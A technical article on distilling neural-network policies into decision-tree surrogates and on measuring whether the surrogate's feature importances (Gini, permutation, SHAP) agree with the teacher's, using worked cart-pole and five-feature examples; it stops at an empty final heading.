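# Does a distilled surrogate inherit the feature importances of the network it imitates?

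## Teachers, students and feature importance

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model to reproduce the outputs of another. The original model, or teacher, is usually a large neural network. The imitator, or student, learns from the teacher's outputs instead of from true labels or rewards. Engineers use distillation to get models that run faster or take less memory, and also to explain the teacher. A person can't follow the arithmetic of a network with a million weights but can read a small decision tree, so an analyst trains a tree to imitate the network and then studies the tree. A student used this way is called a surrogate.

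Many surrogates are built to explain policies in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A policy is a rule, often a deep network, that maps the current state of the world to an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that fit a surrogate to a policy, and half of them use decision trees.

Analysts often take a list of feature importances from such a tree. A feature is one input variable, such as the speed of a ball, and its importance is a score for how much the whole model relies on it. Getting these scores from a fitted tree takes little extra work, and analysts may be tempted to read them as scores for the network too.

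### From a network to a tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of threshold tests ("is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the right?") until it arrives at a leaf, which holds the output. The standard fitting algorithm, CART, works greedily. At each node it tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that leaves the outputs on each side most uniform, and repeats the search on both sides. Distillation changes only where the labels come from. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, describe the usual recipe:

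1. Train the teacher by whatever method suits the task.
2. Run the teacher and record each input together with its output.
3. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.

Step 3 uses the input–output pairs but not the network's weights or internal activity, so anything the tree captures about how the network uses its features must come from those pairs.

The recipe can end there for a classifier, because its outputs don't affect which inputs arrive next, but a policy's outputs do. Suppose a tree imitates a driving network and steers slightly wrong at one bend. The car is now in a position the network would never have put it in, so the training data contain no example of it and another error becomes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability ε on the states its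 teacher visits can make as many as H²ε mistakes over H steps of acting for itself. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected number of mistakes is one along the teacher's route and up to 100 along the student's.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the student on states that it reaches itself. The first round is ordinary distillation. In each later round, the current student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student visits, and a new student trains on all the pairs collected so far. DAgger then returns the student that did best on validation data. The bound on extra cost falls to roughly uHε, where ε is now measured on the students' own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining steps if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

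That u can be as large as H when a single slip forfeits everything. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, one bad push at the wrong moment drops the pole and ends the reward. DAgger counts such a slip as one disagreement like any other. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed an algorithm, VIPER, that takes the stakes into account. It uses the teacher's Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. Writing V(s) for the same quantity when the teacher also picks the first action, VIPER gives each state the weight

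$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the teacher's choice and the worst available one. Before fitting each tree it resamples the DAgger dataset in proportion to these weights. If the teacher's action is worth 10 and the worst action 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, and the state turns up twenty times as often in the training sample. Some teachers have no Q-function, only a probability for each action, and for those VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead.

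The weighting produces much smaller trees. On the Atari game Pong, with seven features describing the ball and paddle, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. Even the smaller tree contains 384 separate tests, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through deep trees of this kind by hand. Importances avoid this problem by reducing hundreds of tests to one number per feature, which I think explains much of their appeal.

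Both refinements also affect those numbers. Li and colleagues warn that some of the states DAgger adds might never occur under the teacher, yet they shape the tree. VIPER then over-represents the dangerous states. These effects are not faults in a method for building good controllers, and Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can verify their safety, not because they explain networks. But an importance computed from the tree's training sample reflects a different mix of states from the one the teacher encounters.

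### Fidelity

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. For a teacher T and student S that choose among discrete actions, and inputs x from a distribution D,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(T,S) = P_{x\sim D}\,[\,S(x) = T(x)\,].$$

If the two models agree on 970 of 1,000 recorded states, fidelity is 0.97 on those states. For numerical outputs, researchers use the root mean squared difference (RMSE) or the correlation between the two models' outputs. The subscript D matters because a tree can agree with a driving network on 97% of the states the network visits but on far fewer of the states the tree itself visits.

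Fidelity also differs from performance, and papers on policies often report only performance. Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which the policy that agrees more with the teacher earns far less. A policy that always moves left agrees with the teacher at every state on its path but one, where it misses the turn that leads to the reward, and so it earns nothing, whereas one that always moves right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the teacher does. Their experiments include a milder case. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree earned the same perfect reward as its network, but a verification tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle could miss the ball, though the network did not fail from there.

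### Three ways to score a feature

The measures below are easiest to compare on a single example. Take 100 recorded cart-pole states, with pole angle and pole velocity each simplified to "low" or "high", and a teacher that pushes right whenever either one is high:

| Pole angle | Pole velocity | Number of states | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 50 | left |
| low | high | 10 | right |
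| high | low | 10 | right |
| high | high | 30 | right |

A tree with two tests reproduces this exactly. It first tests the angle and pushes right if the angle is high; otherwise it tests the velocity. The two features have identical roles in the table, so swapping their names would not change it.

**Gini importance** comes from the tree's own construction. The Gini impurity of a node t is $G(t) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of the node's examples with label c. It is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 for an even mix of two. A feature's importance adds up the impurity removed by every split on that feature, with each split weighted by the share of examples that reach it:

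$$\mathrm{Gini}(j) = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\left[G(t) - \frac{n_{L}}{n_t}G(t_L) - \frac{n_{R}}{n_t}G(t_R)\right].$$

Here n is the number of examples, $n_t$ the number that reach node t, and L and R mark its two branches. At the root of the example tree the labels divide 50–50, so the impurity is 0.5. The angle test sends 40 states to a pure "right" leaf and leaves 60 states, 50 left and 10 right, with impurity 0.278. It therefore removes 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.333 of impurity. The velocity test splits the remaining 60 states into pure leaves, which removes 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167. Rescaled to sum to one, the importances are two thirds for angle and one third for velocity.

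Yet the features are interchangeable. The two-to-one ratio comes entirely from the order of the tests. The features tied at the root, and if CART had split on velocity first, the ratio would be reversed. A random forest averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data, and its usual importance score is the average of the single-tree scores, as *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) explains. For trees that predict numbers, variance replaces Gini impurity.

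A single tree's importances can be even more lopsided. In one of Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, a tree with one test earned the full reward of 200. Its normalised Gini importances must be 1 for the feature in that test and 0 for the other three, regardless of how the network uses those three. The network has no splits, so it has no Gini importances to compare with the tree's.

**Permutation importance** works on any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), shuffled the values of one variable across examples, which breaks its connection with everything else, and recorded how much the forest's error rose. With the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and party as the label, shuffling one particular vote tripled the error. The current definition in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the documentation of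 a widely used software library, is

$$\mathrm{Perm}(j) = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j},$$

where s is the model's score on the intact data and $s_{k,j}$ its score after the k-th shuffle of feature j. In the cart-pole example the tree starts with a score of 1. Shuffling the angle makes it "high" with probability 0.4. Of the 50 low–low states, 20 on average now get the wrong push, and so do 6 of the 10 states where only the angle was high. The score drops by 0.26. Shuffling velocity costs 0.26 as well, so this measure recovers the symmetry that Gini importance missed, on the same tree and the same data.

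Some authors use a ratio instead of a difference. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the loss with the feature shuffled divided by the original loss, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles. A policy has no true labels, so the natural reference for a shuffled teacher is its own unshuffled output. The teacher's original loss is then zero, so the ratio is undefined.

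**SHAP values** answer a narrower question: how much did each feature contribute to this one output? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v_x(A)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set A have their values from input x and the rest are unknown. With F the set of all features, the share of feature j is

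$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{A \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v_x(A\cup\{j\}) - v_x(A)\big].$$

Feature j's share is the average change in the expected output when j is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the features one at a time. The shares always add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

If "right" scores 1 and "left" scores 0, the average output over the 100 states is 0.5. For a state with high angle and low velocity, knowing only the angle gives an expected output of 1. Knowing only the velocity gives 0.4, if the missing angle takes its values from all 100 states (a common approximation that treats the features as independent). Knowing both gives 1. The angle's share is the average of 1 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.4, which is 0.55. Velocity's share is the average of 0.4 − 0.5 and 1 − 1, which is −0.05. The two shares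 add up to 0.5, the difference between this state's output and the average.

These are attributions, scores for a single output, and they can differ sharply from a feature's importance to the model as a whole. In the state with low angle and high velocity, the two shares swap. The same difference appears in linear models with independent features, where Lundberg and Lee give the share as the feature's weight times its distance from its mean. A feature with weight 3 and mean 2 receives 6 when its value is 4 and 0 when its value is 2, though its weight is the same in both cases. To get a global score, analysts usually drop the signs and average over many inputs. For the 100 states, this gives 0.26 for each feature, which matches permutation importance here, though the two measures differ in general.

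SHAP values can also be computed for both the teacher and the student. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists a version for trees, TreeSHAP, and one for neural networks, DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP is an approximation, so part of any difference between a tree's values and a network's may come from approximation error.

### The assumption, in a football model

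In *Cracking the Black Box*, Sun, Davis and colleagues (2020) give a clear example of the inference from tree to network. Their teacher was a deep reinforcement-learning network that used recent events in a football or ice hockey match to estimate each team's probability of scoring the next goal. Their student was a linear model tree, which has a small linear formula at each leaf instead of a constant. They also ran the network on situations that rarely arise in play, such as a shot in place of a pass, and added its outputs to the training data.

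One version of the tree imitated the network closely in estimating the value of football shots. On test data, its RMSE against the network was 0.005, compared with 0.136 for always guessing the mean, and its outputs correlated with the network's at 0.997. The same method fit less closely for the change in scoring chances that a football pass produces, with a correlation of 0.82.

Sun and colleagues measured each feature's importance by summing the variance reduction from its splits, the numerical counterpart of Gini importance. For football shots, whether an opponent blocked the shot ranked highest, at 0.0152 from a single split. Time remaining followed with 0.0071 from 36 splits, and distance to goal with 0.0014 from 31. They present such a ranking as a way for the user to see which features are "most influential for the neural network predictions".

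One piece of evidence in favour comes from an early hockey tree that split repeatedly on the duration of events, which seemed wrong to hockey experts. The team found that a processing error had leaked information into that feature, making it correlate strongly with the network's outputs. But a tree fitted to those outputs will exploit such a correlation, so the episode is better evidence about the data than about the network's internal reliance on duration.

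The ranking has no such check, because Sun and colleagues did not compute importances for the network to compare with the tree's. The ranking is also incomplete for the tree itself, since it sums over splits and leaves out the linear formulas at the leaves. Distance to goal could have a large weight in every leaf and still rank low.

What the inference needs is a link between fidelity and importance. Let $I_D(M)$ be the vector of importances of a model M, one entry per feature, under a fixed measure I and on inputs from D. Given a teacher T and a student S with

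$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(T,S) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

how large can the distance between $I_D(T)$ and $I_D(S)$ be? The measure has to be the same on both sides: in the cart-pole example, Gini and permutation importance disagreed about a single tree. The inputs have to be the same too, which a tree's built-in importances do not ensure after DAgger and VIPER have altered the sample. "Distance" might mean a difference between normalised scores or between rankings. And a small ε does not obviously settle the answer, because, as Fisher and colleagues stress, models that predict about equally well can rely on different features.

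## How agreement between two sets of importances is measured

Suppose an analyst scores every feature for a network and then for the tree that imitates it, using the same measure and the same inputs. This gives two lists of numbers, and researchers have many ways to measure how alike they are. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their methods into 41 groups, and reported that the field has no consensus on which to use.

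Attribution agreement is a convenient name for the similarity between a teacher's feature importances and its student's. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call it internal fidelity to distinguish it from agreement between the models' outputs. They suggest ranking the features by importance for each model and correlating the two rankings. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), in its online catalogue of such methods, lists the average share of top features that the two models have in common as a typical check.

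The choice matters, because a student can do well on one check and badly on another. Here are normalised importances for a teacher and two students, on a task with five features:

| Feature | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.12 |

Student A ranks the features in the same order as the teacher but puts 96% of the importance on feature 1. Student B spreads importance across the features much as the teacher does but ranks several of them out of order.

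### Comparing amounts

Raw importances are often on different scales. If a teacher outputs probabilities and its student outputs a 0-or-1 action, their SHAP values can have different totals even where both rely on the same features in the same proportions. Analysts therefore usually divide each importance by the model's total. Writing $I_j(T)$ and $I_j(S)$ for the teacher's and student's importance for feature j,

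$$p_j = \frac{I_j(T)}{\sum_k I_k(T)}, \qquad q_j = \frac{I_j(S)}{\sum_k I_k(S)}.$$

A simple way to compare the two normalised lists is half the summed absolute difference:

$$H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|.$$

H is the share of importance that would have to move between features to turn one list into the other. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for models that use no features in common. The formula halves the sum of absolute differences because that sum counts every move twice, once for the feature that loses importance and once for the feature that gains it.

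For Student A the differences are 0.56, 0.28, 0.14, 0.093 and 0.047. They add up to 1.12, so H is 0.56. For Student B they add up to 0.24, so H is 0.12. Student A does worse than an uninformative list would. Giving each of the five features 0.2 would produce an H of 0.30, and assigning the teacher's own five values to the features at random would produce an average H of 0.36.

H does not account for order. It also treats a drop from 0.40 to 0.35 the same as a drop from 0.05 to 0, although the student may not use a feature at all if its importance is exactly 0.

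### Comparing orders

Spearman's coefficient compares ranks instead of amounts. If feature j has rank $r_j$ for the teacher and $s_j$ for the student, and there are d features with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (r_j - s_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Student B's ranks are 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, where the teacher's are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Kendall's coefficient instead goes through every pair of features and counts the pairs in the same order for both models ($n_+$) and the pairs in opposite orders ($n_-$):

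$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Five features make ten pairs. Student B has six of them in the teacher's order and four reversed, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. That sounds worse than it is, since 60% of the pairs agree. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, but their values are not interchangeable. Student A scores 1 on both.

Student A is therefore the better match by rank, but student B is the better match by amount. Which measure to use depends on what the analyst wants to claim. An analyst relying on student A would correctly conclude that feature 1 matters most to the teacher, but might also conclude that an engineer could ignore the other four features, which together hold 60% of the teacher's importance. An analyst relying on student B would pick the wrong feature as the most important, though student B's top two features differ by only 0.01.

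When a model is retrained, two features with similar importances may change order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places more than 10% of the time. A rank coefficient counts such a swap the same however close the two importances are.

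Different measures also favor different methods in real comparisons. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces an attribution method and tests it on data where the correct attributions are known. The method had the best Spearman correlation on every dataset and put the least weight on irrelevant features. But LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one input, correctly identified a larger share of the top features on the linear task, and SHAP's share was 0.001 higher on another task.

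Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, use a score that combines order with amount: normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which comes from the evaluation of search engines. In its usual form, the analyst lists the features in the student's order, gives each one credit equal to its importance for the teacher, and discounts the credit further down the list:

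$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{j} p_{\sigma(j)}/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j} p_{(j)}/\log_2(j+1)}.$$

Here σ(j) is the feature that the student ranks j-th, and $p_{(j)}$ is the teacher's j-th largest importance. Student B gets 0.93, because it mostly swaps features of similar importance. If the roles are reversed, so that B's importances supply the credit and the teacher's ranking sets the order, the score is 0.99. Saves and colleagues average the two directions because of this asymmetry. A student that completely reversed the teacher's order would still get 0.65, so a score well above zero doesn't by itself show agreement. NDCG also can't detect Student A's problem, because A's order is perfect and the score doesn't use A's importance values when the teacher supplies the credit.

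### Comparing the top of the list

People who use attributions at work tend to look at the top few features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information they rely on. The corresponding measure is the overlap of the top k:

$$O_k = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(T)\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(S)|}{k}.$$

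$O_k$ ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. Student B's top three features are 2, 1 and 5, so it shares two of the teacher's three and $O_3$ is 0.67. Krishna and colleagues also define a stricter version, which they call "rank agreement", that counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Student B scores 0 on this version for k = 3. Elsewhere, "rank agreement" usually means a Spearman or Kendall coefficient.

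Two sets of k features drawn at random from d share k²/d features on average, so their expected overlap is k/d. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random sets of five would overlap by 5/7, or 0.71, on average, and no two sets of five can overlap by less than 0.6. When k equals d, the overlap is always 1 because both sets contain every feature.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction. With r shared features,

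$$K = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

This is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. It is undefined when k = d. In Kuncheva's example, two lists share two of their top three features out of ten, which gives a raw overlap of 0.67 and a corrected one of 0.52. For Student B the correction changes the picture more:

| k | Raw overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected |
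|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.25 |

The overlap of 0.75 at k = 4 is the lowest possible for two sets of four features chosen from five. Another weakness, which the correction does not remove, is that the result can change sharply with k, as it does between k = 1 and k = 2. An analyst who reports a single k could therefore make Student B look perfect or worse than chance. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared a range of overlap measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. The one measure without a chance correction gave results very different from all the others.

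### Comparing attributions one input at a time

All the measures so far can use one importance per feature for the whole model, but averaging over inputs can hide differences. Suppose the teacher's SHAP values for two features are (0.4, 0) on one input and (0, 0.4) on another, while the student's are (0, 0.4) on the first and (0.4, 0) on the second. The models rely on different features for each input, but their average importances are identical. Their outputs can match too, since the SHAP values add up to 0.4 in every case.

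ShapGAP avoids this by comparing the two models' SHAP vectors on each input and only then averaging. With $\phi^T(x_i)$ and $\phi^S(x_i)$ for the vectors on input $x_i$, and n inputs, the Euclidean version is

$$\mathrm{ShapGAP}_{L2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \phi^T(x_i)-\phi^S(x_i)\big\rVert_2,$$

and the cosine version is

$$\mathrm{ShapGAP}_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{\phi^T(x_i)\cdot\phi^S(x_i)}{\lVert\phi^T(x_i)\rVert_2\,\lVert\phi^S(x_i)\rVert_2}\right).$$

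For the two swapped inputs, the Euclidean gap is 0.57 and the cosine gap is 1, the value for vectors with nothing in common.

The Euclidean version is in the units of the model's output, so a gap of 0.1 for a probability isn't comparable to a gap of 0.1 for a steering angle in degrees. A few inputs with very large differences can dominate the average. The distance also reflects ordinary errors in imitating the network's output. SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, so if the two models' totals differ by δ on some input, their vectors must be at least δ/√d apart, where d is the number of features. With four features and a difference of 0.2, the gap on that input is at least 0.1, even if the two models rely on their features in very similar ways.

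The cosine version ignores the length of the vectors. If the teacher's values are (0.4, 0.2) and the student's are (0.2, 0.1), the cosine gap is 0 and the Euclidean gap is 0.22. The cosine is undefined when either vector is all zeros, which happens when a student always gives the same output.

Correlation is another option. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) compares image classifiers by plotting the student's relevance score for each pixel against the teacher's and computing Pearson's correlation. Some researchers square it. For teacher attributions $a_i$ and student attributions $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$,

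$$R^2 = \frac{\big[\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)\big]^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}.$$

Exact agreement would put every point of the plot on the diagonal, but the squared correlation is 1 for points on any straight, sloping line. It is therefore 1 even when all the student's attributions are half the teacher's. It is also 1 when they are the teacher's with the signs reversed, because squaring removes the sign of the correlation. Analysts who report the square should also check the unsquared coefficient, which would be −1 in this case.

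Researchers also need to state what i runs over. If it covers every feature on every input at once, a single feature with large attributions can make the correlation high. Computing a correlation for each input and averaging the results keeps a few inputs with large attributions from dominating the result, but it doesn't give features with small attributions more influence within an input.

Applied to the five-feature example, the distance measures and the squared correlation all favour B:

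| Measure | Perfect match | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the summed difference | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Squared correlation | 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Spearman | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Student A's squared correlation of 0.60 is rather high for a list that far from the teacher's. It comes almost entirely from feature 1, which is the largest in both lists. Reporting one measure of amount and one of order would show the problem with either student. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares three ways of scoring database columns, similarly recommends combining tests that keep or remove the top columns with direct comparisons of rankings and distributions.

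### When there are only a few features

The cart-pole task has four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Four features have 4! = 24 possible orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of exactly matching the teacher's. Swapping two adjacent features in the teacher's ranking still gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.8, and 4 of the 24 orders score at least that high. With five features, 27 of the 120 orders score at least 0.5, which was Student B's coefficient.

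It is easy to report the chance level beside the result. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025), which ranks AI agents by their influence on a shared task, does so by giving 1/n! as the probability of ranking n agents exactly right by chance.

For control tasks, though, random order is too easy a baseline. In *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (2024), tree policies learned cart-pole from recorded data, and the pole's angle and angular velocity were more important than the cart's position and velocity. Any two policies that keep the pole up might share that pattern, whether or not one imitates the other. If both rank the two pole features above the two cart features, only four orders are possible. A perfect match then happens by chance one time in four, and Spearman's coefficient cannot fall below 0.6. A more informative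 baseline would be a tree that learned the task without the teacher's outputs. If that tree agrees with the teacher as well as the distilled tree does, the agreement is little evidence that distillation passed on the teacher's importances.

### Zeros and ties

A small tree may never split on some features, and those features all get a Gini importance of exactly zero. They tie at the bottom of the student's ranking, while the teacher's ranking usually has no ties because a network's importances are rarely exactly zero.

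The one-test cart-pole tree from Bastani and colleagues' experiments has normalised importances of (1, 0, 0, 0). If the teacher's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), both rank the same feature first. The standard way to compute Spearman's coefficient is to give the tree's three tied features their average rank, 3, and take Pearson's correlation between the two lists of ranks, which gives 0.77. But a program that ranks features by their sorted positions will break the ties arbitrarily, for example by the order of the columns in the data file. The coefficient can then be anything from 0.2 to 1 for the same tree and teacher.

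Kendall's coefficient has a similar problem. Three of the six pairs agree, none disagree and three are tied. Dividing by all six pairs gives 0.5. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_+-n_-}{\sqrt{(n_0-t_T)(n_0-t_S)}},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of pairs and $t_T$ and $t_S$ are the numbers of pairs tied for the teacher and for the student. Here it gives 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. Half the summed difference needs no such decision and is 0.5.

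*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) provides a real example by comparing an ordinary decision tree with a neural network built to work like one, though neither model imitated the other. The paper ranks the network's features by how often the network ignored each of them in ten training runs. On a cancer survival dataset with three features, the network ignored two of them in every run. Of the three pairs of features, one is therefore tied, one is in the same order as in the tree's ranking and one is reversed, so Kendall's coefficient is 0. With so few pairs, reversing the order of either untied pair would have changed the coefficient greatly.

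Ties affect top-k overlap too, since the one-test tree has no definite second feature. They also affect more elaborate measures such as rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap at every depth of two lists, with more weight near the top. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) describes three variants of this measure whose results depend on how they handle ties.

### Negative scores and lost totals

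Normalised importances can be read as shares only if none is negative. Permutation importance is negative when shuffling a feature improves the score. This can happen when the score is reward or accuracy on true labels, but not when it is agreement with the model's own unshuffled outputs, because that agreement starts at its maximum.

Suppose a model's raw scores are (0.30, 0.10, −0.05, −0.05). Clipping the negative scores to zero gives normalised importances of (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), while taking absolute values gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Half the summed absolute difference between the two is 0.20, which is more than the distance between Student B and its teacher, even though both sets describe the same model. Dividing by the plain total is worse, because it gives the first feature a share of 1 and the last two −0.17 each.

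Clipping seems the better choice for permutation importance, where a small negative score is usually noise around zero and the absolute value would turn that noise into importance. A negative SHAP value is different, because it records that a feature pushed the output down. The usual global score therefore drops the signs before averaging, and Saves and colleagues write it as

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

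Averaging first would give an importance of zero to a feature that adds 0.3 on half the inputs and subtracts 0.3 on the other half.

Normalising also removes information about how much a model relies on its inputs overall. Suppose shuffling each of four features in turn lowers a teacher's score by 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and lowers its student's score by a tenth as much each time. The two models then have identical normalised importances, even though the student hardly responds to its inputs.

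Something close to this can happen when a teacher favours a few actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that controls a simulated power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, so replacing a whole state with another drawn at random from the full set of samples would change the tree's action less than 20% of the time. Normalised importances would hide how little the tree relies on its inputs, so a comparison should report the raw totals next to them.

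### Adding up groups of features

When a model has hundreds of inputs, analysts often add up the importances within groups of related features. This can never increase half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets, because differences of opposite sign within a group cancel and those of the same sign add up to the same total. Grouping can raise or lower rank agreement.

If features 1 and 2 form one group and the other three form another, the teacher's importances become (0.70, 0.30) and Student B's become (0.67, 0.33). Half the summed difference between them falls from 0.12 to 0.03, and Spearman's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1. If feature 1 is instead left on its own and the other four are grouped together, the teacher's importances become (0.40, 0.60) and Student A's become (0.96, 0.04). Spearman's coefficient for Student A then drops from 1 to −1, while half the summed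 difference stays at 0.56.

Dmitruka and Freivalds report permutation importance for single features and for groups of features. The teacher's most important single feature was the load on one power line, whereas the tree's was a setting that determines how one element connects to the grid. The models also differed at the group level, where line loads were most important for the teacher and connection settings for the tree. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than a mismatch between single features, which could arise if the two models relied on different members of the same group.

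A sum of permutation importances is also not quite the importance of the group. In the 100-state cart-pole example, shuffling angle and velocity separately gives each an importance of 0.26, for a total of 0.52, but shuffling them together as a pair gives an importance of 0.50. The right groups are not always obvious, and an analyst who sets them after seeing the importances could choose ones that make a student look better than it is.

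## What matching outputs does and does not guarantee

A student can match its teacher on every input and still share no features with it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example that has only two features. The value of x₁ comes from a standard normal distribution, and x₂ always equals x₁. The teacher B and the student E each output 0 or 1:

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0].$$

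x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input that occurs, so the models always agree on those inputs and fidelity is 1. Yet the teacher ignores x₁ and the student ignores x₂ (their Theorem 3.1). Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't expose the difference. That would take an input where the features differ, such as (1, −1), for which the student outputs 1 and the teacher outputs 0.

Exact duplicates are rare in real data, and Theorem 3.2 covers features that are merely related. It imagines a user who objects to some features, such as race, and expects to see others. A model is acceptable to this user if it uses the expected features and none of the prohibited ones. The teacher is not acceptable, but the user sees only a student, and will trust the teacher if the student is acceptable and disagrees with the teacher on no more than a share ε₊ of inputs. Writing L(M, M′) for the share of inputs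 on which two models disagree, Lakkaraju and Bastani show that such a student exists whenever

$$L(E,B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A \le \varepsilon_+.$$

- L(E, B) is the disagreement between the teacher and the best student of any sort, prohibited features included. It is small if this type of student can imitate the teacher well.
- ε_R = L(B₊, B), where B₊ is the acceptable model closest to the teacher. B₊ can be as complex as the teacher. ε_R is small if the permitted features carry enough information to make up for the prohibited ones.
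- ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), where E′ is the best student of B₊ and E₊ is the best acceptable one. It should be close to zero, because B₊ doesn't use the prohibited features and a student of it has little need for them.

(The paper prints the two parts of ε_A in the opposite order, which would make it negative. The theorem follows from the order given here.)

The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on an input, at least one of them must disagree there with any third model. Disagreement therefore obeys the triangle inequality, and

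$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E_+,B_+)+\varepsilon_R = L(E',B_+)+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_R \le L(E,B_+)+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_R \le L(E,B)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A.$$

The restriction error ε_R counts twice because the argument goes from the teacher to B₊ and back. With L(E, B) = 0.02, ε_R = 0.03 and ε_A = 0.01, the total is 0.09, so a user who accepts 90% fidelity could trust a teacher that uses a prohibited feature.

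The theorem proves only that a misleading student exists, and an ordinary distillation run might not find it. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for one in an experiment on bail decisions. Their student reached 98.2% fidelity without the race and gender features that its teacher used.

### A bound on the gap

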